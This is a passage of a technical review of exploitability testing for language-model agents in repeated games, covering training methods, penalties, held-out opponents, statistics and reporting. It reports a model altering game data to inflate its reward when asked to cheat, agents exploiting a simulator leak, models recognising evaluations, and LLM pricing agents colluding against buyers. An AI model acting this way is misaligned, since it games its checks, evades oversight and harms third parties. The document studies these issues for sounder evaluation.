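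For Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.96$ and divided payoffs by 100. In the last round, an agent with the losing hand might demand ten coins when it had demanded none in the comparison matches. It would gain 5 and its partner would lose 50, so $A^1 = 0.05$ and $A^2 = -0.5$. Ordinary training would reinforce this greedy demand regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. With the extra term, the credit is $0.05 - 0.96H_t$. If the match has gone well for the agent, with $H_t = 0.2$, the credit is −0.14 and the update discourages the demand. If it has gone badly, with $H_t = -0.2$, the credit is +0.24, nearly five times what ordinary training would give.

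In the first round there is no history, so the extra term is zero. The agent has to learn to open with cooperation from the higher reward this brings in later rounds once partners reciprocate.

The update needs the partner's payoffs, so it suits simulated matches better than live ones against a stranger. The trained agent doesn't need them.

If $\beta$ is too small, agents still learn to be greedy. If it is too large, they can increase the extra term by making their own results worse, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues tried three values and for each game used the smallest that reliably prevented greed: 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

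### Ablations and failed runs

An *ablation* removes one component of a method to find out what it contributes. These are average payoffs per round over three training runs, with the payoffs for mutual greed and full cooperation for comparison:

| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without earlier versions as partners** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
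| **Without the group comparison** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **Without the extra term ($\beta = 0$)** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| *Mutual greed* | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| *Full cooperation* | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |

The extra term is the only component that matters in all three games. Practising against earlier versions was essential in Split No-Comm but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. Comparing matches with the same random hands was essential in Trust-and-Split, where luck has a large effect on payoffs. Without this comparison, the agents hardly learned and stayed near the untrained model's payoff, which happens to be close to that of greedy agents.

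The ablations measure how well the agents cooperate, but not how well they resist exploitation. Agents trained on summed rewards would have had the highest score in Trust-and-Split, at 49.9. Finding out which components make the agents robust would require running each ablated version against greedy opponents.

Two of the eight full Trust-and-Split runs turned greedy, as described earlier. Piche and colleagues report that in the runs that performed poorly, the probabilities the model assigned to its words during play stopped matching those used in training. The updates got worse, the model's language drifted, and its output often broke the required format. It isn't clear whether this mismatch caused the greed or followed it. The method also failed on a second model family. All three runs with Olmo3 7B, which used the settings tuned for Qwen, produced malformed text after about 400 steps.

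A developer can discard greedy runs by looking at their self-play payoffs, without using the exploitability test. Choosing runs by their scores against greedy opponents instead would inflate those scores.

### An exploitability penalty in the reward

Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO) has this objective:

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\,e(\pi) - \lambda_c\,c(\pi) - \lambda_x\,x(\pi).$$

The first term is the agent's payoff. The others are penalties for exploitability, for collusion, and for harm such as lost welfare or failed negotiations. Arumugam and colleagues use three opponent pools to estimate the first three terms:

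- **The training pool** provides the payoff $u$. In the prisoner's dilemma, it includes tit-for-tat and grim.
- **The exploit pool** provides $e$. It includes always-defect.
- **The collusive pool** provides $c$. It contains always-cooperate, to reveal whether the agent is greedy towards a willing partner.

Exploitability is an average over the exploit pool $\mathcal{E}$:

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{o \in \mathcal{E}}\big[u(o, \pi) - u_{\text{fair}}\big].$$

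In the prisoner's dilemma the fair payoff is 3, so this is the deviation gain with full cooperation as its baseline.

Arumugam and colleagues write that each strategy must appear in only one pool, and that overlap is a bug that "nullifies the safety gradient". But in their own list, the training and exploit pools share a near-equilibrium player in Kuhn poker and a player that demands eight coins out of ten in the simpler negotiation game.

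Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, each went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they learned to imitate examples of scripted strategies, and then through SEPO. The table gives their exploitability scores, where lower is better.

| Game | Model | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
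| **Auction** | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| **Simple negotiation** | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| **Negotiation with private values** | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| **Kuhn poker** | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

(Elsewhere they give Gemma's prisoner's dilemma scores as 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703. SEPO brings no improvement over the untrained model either way.)

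SEPO lowered the score relative to the untrained model in five of the ten cases and raised it in four. The main results include each model only on the negotiation game that suited it better, and the two less favourable cases are in an appendix. Gemma's score in the harder negotiation game rose slightly, but its payoff there rose by 81%, from 6.04 to 10.93.

Fine-tuning raised the score in five cases and lowered it in four. Arumugam and colleagues think that imitating cooperative players makes a model too accommodating, and the training examples partly support this. In the simple negotiation game, half the examples came from players that split evenly or conceded, and both models became more exploitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, 82% of the examples came from the tit-for-tat, grim and always-defect strategies, and Qwen became less exploitable.

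The scores appear to be payoff gaps, not the quantity in the formula. Always-defect can earn at most 5 a round, only 2 more than the fair payoff, so the formula can't produce Qwen's 5.000. In an eight-round game, each round in which an agent cooperates with always-defect adds $5/8 = 0.625$ to the payoff gap. Qwen's three scores fit an agent that cooperated in eight rounds, then five, then two. Gemma's 0.625 is what tit-for-tat would score, so SEPO had little to correct.

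An agent can also get a zero by giving up coins it could have had. In the simple negotiation game, the exploiters demand seven or eight coins out of ten, and neither side gets anything if the demands exceed ten. If Qwen's zero is a payoff gap, it must have refused every deal with them. That would have cost it two or three coins a round, and the scripted opponents would not have lowered their demands in response.

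### Why a shared penalty has no effect

SEPO also uses GRPO. It compares matches against the same training opponent, separately for each round. Let $u_{t,r}$ be the payoff in round $t$ of match $r$, and let $P$ be the sum of the weighted penalties. If $P$ is the same for every match, subtracting the group's mean removes it:

$$(u_{t,r} - P) - (\bar{u}_t - P) = u_{t,r} - \bar{u}_t.$$

The next step divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't depend on $P$ either. Subtracting a constant baseline never changes what such a method learns on average, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also uses this property.

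Comparing matches round by round does not solve the problem. Arumugam and colleagues recognise the problem when the comparison covers whole matches, but argue that comparing by round solves it because payoffs differ between rounds. However, each comparison is between matches in the same round, and the penalty $P$ is the same in all of them. Suppose two matches have payoffs of 5 and 3 in round four. Without a penalty, their differences from the mean are +1 and −1. A penalty of 2 reduces the rewards to 3 and 1, but the differences are still +1 and −1.

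The paper also describes SEPO as computing the exploitability penalty separately for each match, using a freshly sampled opponent. But its printed algorithm calculates the penalty $P$ once for each training opponent, before the matches begin, and subtracts it from every reward.

Separate estimates wouldn't be enough if they came from separate games. The same policy plays every match in the group, so the estimates would differ only by luck unrelated to the moves being compared. SEPO's main description uses two matches per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, with groups of that size, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. An unlucky estimate could therefore reverse the sign and reinforce the worse move.

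If the code follows the printed algorithm, SEPO's reinforcement learning rewarded only payoffs against the training pool. That could explain some of the gains. Each comparison uses one round's payoff, and defecting earns more than cooperating against the same move, so payoff training alone could teach a model to cooperate less with an opponent that always defects. It could also explain why Qwen earned 2.38 a round instead of 1.64 against the training pool in the prisoner's dilemma.

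Arumugam and colleagues claim an advantage over training on payoffs alone, but they report no run with the penalty weights set to zero. They did compare the two ways of grouping rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability was 0.33 when rewards were grouped by whole match and 0.312 when they were grouped by round, with overlapping margins of error. That comparison changes how the method assigns credit to moves, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalties. A zero-weight run with otherwise identical settings would show whether the penalties made any difference.

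### Penalising the moves themselves

A penalty can train an agent only if it varies with the moves that the update reinforces. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a penalty for a different purpose, to stop an agent revealing its client's secrets during tasks such as rental negotiations. For each message, the agent writes several candidate replies. A second language model, playing the other side, reads each reply and lists the private facts it can infer. The reward is the reply's usefulness minus half its leakage, which is the share of sensitive information it gives away. Each reply gets its own penalty, so the penalty doesn't cancel out in the update.

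Training reduced leakage from Qwen3-4B from 57.7% to 19.0% and raised its usefulness score from 52.5% to 59.5%. When the team removed the opponent's guesses from training and had a judge compare replies directly with the list of secrets, leakage after training was 41.6%. The team ran this version only once, but it leaked more than any of the three standard runs. The opponent's guesses evidently made a large difference, although leaking secrets isn't the same as losing money in a game.

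The equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma would be to update the agent on its moves in matches against the exploit pool. The penalty would then affect what the agent learns, but this training could also make the agent a bad partner.

Suppose an agent plays half its eight-round matches against tit-for-tat and half against always-defect. Its reward is its total payoff minus $\lambda$ times what always-defect earns. Leaving last-round defection aside, we can compare two agents. The first opens by cooperating. The second opens by defecting, then cooperates only with opponents that cooperated in the first round.

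| Agent | Earns against tit-for-tat | Earns against always-defect | Always-defect earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opens with cooperation** | 24 | 7 | 12 |
| **Opens with defection** | 23 | 8 | 8 |

Both agents earn 31 in total, so any positive $\lambda$ favours the one that opens with defection. But when two copies of that agent meet, both defect in the first round, each then treats the other as an always-defect opponent, and they earn 1 a round for the whole match. A developer can prevent this by including matches between copies in the reward, but SEPO's payoff term uses only the scripted training pool.

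### Models that write policies as code

A language model can also improve a policy by rewriting it. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs to control ten agents in two games. All ten agents ran the same program. After each evaluation, the model received its code and the average reward, then revised the program. It made three revisions. In one version of the experiment, it also received four measures of group performance: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

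In the game Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if somebody gives up some reward to clean a river. The extra measures raised Gemini's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and Claude's from 1.14 to 1.37. Gallego's explanation is that too little cleaning and too much can produce the same average reward, so the reward alone isn't enough to identify which mistake to fix. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much.

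These scores come only from self-play, which may have encouraged the models to remove useful defences. In Gathering, agents compete for apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. When given the extra measures, a model wrote a program that divided the map into territories and never fired. When given only the reward, it wrote routines for fighting rivals, which Gallego describes as wasting actions. Fighting does waste actions among copies, but it might help against an intruder that ignores territories.

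Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat. The programs had access to the game's internal data, and the model found five ways to alter it. In Cleanup, one agent playing among nine simple apple collectors raised its reward from 17 to 999 by creating its own apples. This also raised the group's efficiency, its welfare score, to 5.99, more than twice the best average for honest programs in that game.

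Another attack removed the rivals from play indefinitely. A program that did this would pass any exploitability test, since its opponents could no longer act. Adding an exploitability score to the feedback would not have prevented cheating. Preventing it requires giving the programs read-only access to the game or running them in a separate process. Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs, where no one had requested it.

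### Held-out opponents

Once a pool of opponents has influenced training, a good score against it may mean only that the agent has learned to handle those particular opponents. For example, the agent that opens with defection does well against both of its training opponents, but training gave it no incentive to guard against defection after the first round. An opponent that cooperates in the first round and defects in the other seven scores 35 against it, compared with 24 for mutual cooperation.

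The remedy is to keep some opponents out of training. These *held-out opponents* must not influence the reward, the settings or the choice of which saved version to keep. SEPO's results for Qwen in Kuhn poker show why the choice of version matters. The score was 0.000 at step 75 but 0.847 at the end of training, worse than the untrained model's 0.705. Arumugam and colleagues used the exploit pool itself to select the best version, and reported step 75. So the pool affected the published result even if the penalty had no effect on learning. They could have chosen the version with one pool and reported its score against another. They list payoff against unfamiliar opponents among their metrics but leave it out of their results tables.

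Huang and colleagues ran a held-out test. Their agents had trained against Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the team then replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Agent | Opponent | Leakage before training | Leakage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | Training opponent | 57.7% | 14.3% |
| | Held-out opponent | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | Training opponent | 37.0% | 3.7% |
| | Held-out opponent | 33.5% | 6.0% |

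For Qwen3-4B, the reduction against the held-out opponent, Claude Haiku, was 86.5% as large as against the training opponent, and for Llama it was 82.5% as large. Most of what the agents learned carried over to a different model. But this was a fairly mild test, because Haiku followed the same kind of instructions as the training opponent and nobody had trained it to extract secrets from these agents.

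The team also trained a Qwen3-4B agent against Claude Haiku. Its leakage was 37.3%, compared with an average of 19.0% for the agents trained against the Qwen opponent. They conclude that the Qwen opponent provides better training. However, they tested both kinds of agent against the Qwen opponent, which only one kind had faced in training. The held-out test suggests that this familiarity reduces leakage by about six percentage points, so it probably explains only part of the 18-point difference. Testing both kinds against a third model would settle whether the Qwen opponent provides better training.

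A held-out opponent should also behave differently from the training opponents. If an agent has practised against a player that defects once in round five, a player that defects once in round six is hardly new. In a game as small as Kuhn poker, the tester can avoid this problem by calculating an exact best response, which Arumugam and colleagues could have done instead of relying on two scripted players.

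In larger games, a tester can train a new exploiter after the agent's training has finished, so the agent can't have practised against it. Piche and colleagues' exploiters were held out in this sense, and their greedy agents had also played no part in training the Advantage Alignment agents. These opponents are no longer held out once a developer retrains the agent in response to the test results.

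## What a pass or a fail establishes

Even a tester who trains new exploiters tries only a few of the opponents that an agent could meet. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the opponent pool, let $\Sigma$ be every opponent that the rules allow, and write $D(\sigma)$ for the deviation gain of opponent $\sigma$. Because the pool is part of the larger set,

$$\max_{\sigma \in \mathcal{O}} D(\sigma) \;\leq\; \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} D(\sigma).$$

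The tester measures the left side but wants to know the right side, which is the agent's exploitability. If one opponent gains 0.5 a round, exploitability is at least 0.5, however many other opponents fail. If no opponent gains anything, the tester knows only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every agent because an opponent can copy the agent's policy and break even.

For the deviation gain, the two sides are equal when the pool contains a best response to the agent. For the shortfall, they are equal when the pool contains the opponent that gives the agent its lowest payoff, which may be a different opponent. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, no opponent can reduce tit-for-tat's payoff below the 0.9 a round it earns against always-defect. A pool containing only always-defect therefore measures tit-for-tat's worst shortfall exactly, at 0.1. But the same pool gives a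 deviation gain of −1.6, when the true maximum is 0.2.

The two sides can differ greatly. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker player that calls every bet, with 200 big blinds at stake per hand. An exploiter that could only fold or call won nothing from it on average. A best responder would wait until all the cards were out and then bet everything whenever it was more likely than not to win. It would bet on half of all hands and win three quarters of those bets, for an average of $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)\times 200 = 50$ big blinds a hand.

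An exploiter's gain is only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, so it can't reliably rank agents. If exploiters gain 0.1 against one agent and 0.3 against another, the first agent may still be more exploitable, because its exploiters may have been worse. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents by having one exploiter play against six copies of an agent. When the exploiters had only a few samples of the agent's play, two of the new training methods appeared to produce less exploitable agents than imitation learning did. The comparison was less clear with the best exploiters the researchers could find.

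### Sampling error and the choice of exploiter

An exploiter demonstrates a weakness only if its gain is too large to be luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value, and it needs no assumption about how payoffs are distributed except their range. If $\bar{u}$ is the average over $n$ independent games, $u$ is the true value, and payoffs lie between 0 and $R$, then

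$$\Pr\big(|\bar{u} - u| \geq t\big) \leq 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\right).$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a 95% interval. With 256 games and payoffs per round between 0 and 5,

$$t = 5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 256}} \approx 0.42.$$

Here $n$ is the number of games, not rounds, because the rounds of one game influence each other. Treating the 2,560 rounds as independent would give an interval of ±0.13, which is much too narrow.

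The deviation gain is less certain than either payoff because it is the difference between two averages. With 256 games against the exploiter and 256 in self-play, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 0.60 either side of the estimated gain. Narrowing that to 0.2, the size of the last-round gain against tit-for-tat, would take about 2,300 games of each kind. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most widely spread payoffs possible, so the usual calculation from the standard deviation often gives a much narrower interval. If the average payoff per round had a standard deviation of 0.5 between games, 256 games would give an interval of about 0.06 either side for a single payoff.

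Picking the strongest of several exploiters biases the score upward, as described in the section on training an opponent. Even if none of them can exploit the agent, the highest score will tend to be above zero, and a tester who relies on it would report a weakness that doesn't exist. The highest score is therefore not a lower bound on exploitability, even on average.

New games fix this because the luck that made one exploiter look best doesn't carry over. That exploiter's average gain in the new games is an unbiased estimate of its true gain, which can't exceed the agent's exploitability. If running new games is impractical, the tester can widen the intervals to cover all the exploiters. With ten exploiters and the payoffs in the example above, that increases the margin from 0.42 to 0.54.

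An exploiter can also get an unfair advantage by seeing the agent's move early. Some exploiters query the agent to predict its move. If the tester then plays the same answer the exploiter saw, the exploiter wins every game of matching pennies, even against a model that chooses perfectly at random. Lisý and Bowling avoid this by drawing a new sample for the move the program actually plays.

### Prompts, training runs and copies

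A pass applies to the policy the tester ran, and small changes to the prompt can produce a very different policy. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt described the model as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

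Against an opponent that always cooperates, the model earned 2.00 more per round with the table than with the paragraph. The payoffs allow no larger difference, so the model must have defected practically every round with the table and cooperated practically every round with the paragraph. When two copies played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The largest difference between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a tester can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

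Ye and colleagues found only small effects from changing how they displayed the match history. Piche and colleagues noticed that their models were sensitive to the format required for stating moves, and used a single format throughout. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports large inconsistencies between languages in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that will negotiate in French should be tested in French.

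Playing more games measures one trained agent more precisely but doesn't show what another training run would produce. The eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split averaged 41.6 in self-play, with a standard deviation of 8.5 between runs. That gives a rough 95% interval of 34 to 49 for the method's average, no matter how many games each agent plays. Two of the eight runs turned greedy, which is compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 65%. Even with no failures in eight runs, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 31%.

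A close copy of a tested agent may be much easier to exploit than the original. Two tit-for-tat players never defect against each other, so a record of their games contains no response to a defection. A model that learns from this record to cooperate every time matches every move in it, but a best responder gains 2 a round against the copy and only 0.2 against the original. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows more generally that a small imitation error limits how much the copies' payoffs can differ from the originals', but does not by itself limit how much an opponent can gain by exploiting the copies. Anyone who compresses, fine-tunes or imitates a tested agent should therefore test the new version.

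### Coalitions, higher stakes and tools

Testing with one exploiter at a time can miss a weakness that takes two opponents to exploit. Suppose three agents divide 30 coins by majority vote, and the tested agent always votes for equal shares. A lone exploiter playing with two copies of the agent can't win a vote for any other split, so it gets no more than its equal share of 10 coins. Two exploiters can vote to take 15 coins each and leave the agent with none. Piche and colleagues tested only two-player games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes how language models behave in larger groups, where coalitions may form, as an open question.

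The same paper examines whether models behave differently when every payoff in a game is multiplied by the same number. This doesn't change the best response, but it might change a language model's behaviour. Stakes can also rise within a match, as they do when a supplier builds trust with small orders before taking a large one. If the last round of the prisoner's dilemma were worth a hundred times as much as each of the others, an opponent that cooperated for nine rounds and then defected against an agent playing tit-for-tat would earn 527, compared with 327 for cooperating throughout, and the agent would get 27. In the standard test, where every round has equal stakes, defecting in the last round gains the opponent only 2 points.

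A pass after ten rounds is weak evidence that an agent will resist exploitation by a partner it deals with for a year. Longer matches give an opponent more time to build trust or wear down the agent's resistance, and in the shaping experiments the attack took many matches.

Tools give an agent moves that the tester never included in the game. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), language-model agents designed drones by running experiments in a simulator. Agents with tools probed the simulator's interface and found an identifier that revealed which hidden scenario they were in. This raised drone survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials, until the researchers fixed the leak. The task was not a negotiation, but a bargaining agent with tools might similarly look for its opponent's instructions or the highest price its opponent would accept. An exploitability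 test that allows only messages and demands would not show whether the tested agent protects its own instructions and price limit from such a search.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent that can tell when it is being tested may be careful during the test and careless in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

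These scores show what models can do when asked directly, but not that a model considers whether it is being tested during a negotiation, or that it would change its behaviour if it did. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between evaluation and deployment prompts.

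The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change depended on the model.

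In exploitability tests, it is especially hard to predict which way a model's behaviour will shift when it recognises the test. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma might play textbook tit-for-tat in the test and then believe whatever a real supplier tells it. Or it might defect because it knows that nobody will lose real money, and cooperate too readily elsewhere. Renaming the moves A and B, as Piche and colleagues did, probably helps only a little, because the model still sees the payoff table. A tester can at least mix transcripts from the test and from real negotiations, ask the model to tell them apart, and publish its score with the results.

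### Unexploitable agents that do harm

An agent can protect itself and still take advantage of weaker agents. In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 against unconditional cooperators, who averaged 102.7. Each side would have earned 127.5 under full cooperation, so the cooperators lost almost four times what the trained agents gained. Two of the eight runs had turned greedy, but they don't account for the whole gap. If those two treated cooperators as the scripted greedy agent does, the other six still averaged about 131, while the cooperators they played averaged about 114.

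In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents averaged 44.9 and the cooperators 37.1, but this exploitation may have come entirely from the two failed runs, in which the agents were greedy. If those two runs did as well against cooperators as the greedy agents did in the tournament, the other six runs averaged about 43 and their partners about 44.

Agents can also cooperate with each other at somebody else's expense. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied two sellers that repeatedly set prices and can see what the other charged. High prices are good for both sellers and bad for buyers, but each seller is tempted to undercut the other. The researchers measured collusion by how far the sellers' average profit $\bar{r}$ had risen from the competitive level $r^N$ towards the level $r^M$ that a monopolist would choose:

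$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar{r} - r^N}{r^M - r^N}.$$

Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 pricing policies with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. They calculated a best response to each policy and sorted the policies by how well each did with its training partner and against the best response. Some colluded with their training partner but did badly against a best responder. Others, which they call "robust colluding", did well against both.

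Finally, they treated the choice of pricing agent as a game between the two sellers. Each seller chose a type of policy and how fast it would keep learning, then played against a seller it had not trained with. After 10,000 rounds between sellers with equal costs, the collusion index was about 70% in one equilibrium and 50% in a mixed equilibrium where sellers used robust colluding policies about half the time. When one seller had lower costs, it did better by competing, and collusion no longer persisted.

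Language models also colluded in tests by Luo and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 mini records of earlier games and various strategy hints. Two of these setups were equilibria, and both earned close to the full-collusion profit. One used a record of playing a robust colluding policy, without a strategy hint. The other used a record of playing tit-for-tat, with a hint to predict the partner's strategy and respond to it. Without a record or a hint, GPT-5 mini charged the competitive price unless the game started with high prices. The matches lasted only 50 rounds and allowed four prices, so they show that such collusion is possible but not how common it would be in a real market.

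A robust colluding seller would do well on exploitability, and also on welfare if welfare includes only the players. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high, and buyers save a total of 6 a round when both sellers cut prices. The total payoff, including buyers, is then $3+3=6$ under mutual cooperation and $1+1+6=8$ under mutual defection. Tit-for-tat is harmful in this case because it helps keep prices high, but a tester can see the harm only by including the buyers' payoffs.

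### The case against the test

A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that they matter outside the laboratory. The games have a few players and a few moves, and the tester made up the payoffs, which may not match what a client wants. For instance, someone whose agent arranges meetings with a colleague may be happy for it to give way. Many real opponents care about their reputation, and most will never look for a weakness, so an agent could fail the test badly and never lose anything in use.

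This is a good reason to distrust a pass but a weaker reason to ignore a failure, at least when the opponent was simple. Always-defect needs no training and no knowledge of the agent, and somebody could play it out of stubbornness alone. An agent that loses to it 0 to 50 lacks a defence in a game where the payoffs are visible and the defence is a single rule. The agent might do better in a richer setting, but the developer would need evidence of that.

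One capable attacker can supply a method to many people who could not have discovered it themselves. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn their attack on KataGo and use it to beat the program without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training.

The reply is less convincing when an attack takes a lot of computing power, so a test result should include how much was used. Tseng and colleagues define robustness partly by how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that beats the agent. They also ask whether the agent avoids mistakes that a human wouldn't make, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer. Reporting the computing power makes it clearer what a pass establishes. For the Advantage Alignment agents, eight exploiters, each trained for about 12 hours on one processor, learned on average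 to cooperate. This doesn't show what would happen with an attacker that had a thousand times the computing power.

### What to report

A reader needs the following facts to judge a result:

- The exact model and prompt, the temperature, the amount of reasoning, and whether the agent remembers earlier matches or keeps learning.
- The payoffs, the number of rounds, what the players know about when the match ends, and which messages and tools they can use.
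- Every opponent in the pool and how the tester obtained it. For trained exploiters, this includes the starting model, the computing time, the number of attempts, and whether the same method can exploit an agent with a known weakness.
- Whether any of the opponents influenced the agent's training or the choice of which version to test.
- Both sides' payoffs in every pairing, including self-play and matches with cooperative agents, along with the security value and the exact definition of exploitability.
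- The number of independent games and training runs, the confidence intervals, the results for each run, and whether the score of the strongest exploiter comes from new games.
- Which prompts, formats and languages the tester tried, and which plausible variations remain untested. Ye and colleagues recommend stating the untested ones, since no single study can cover everything.
- How well the model can distinguish the test from real use.
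- What the agent's behaviour costs people who are not playing, such as buyers.
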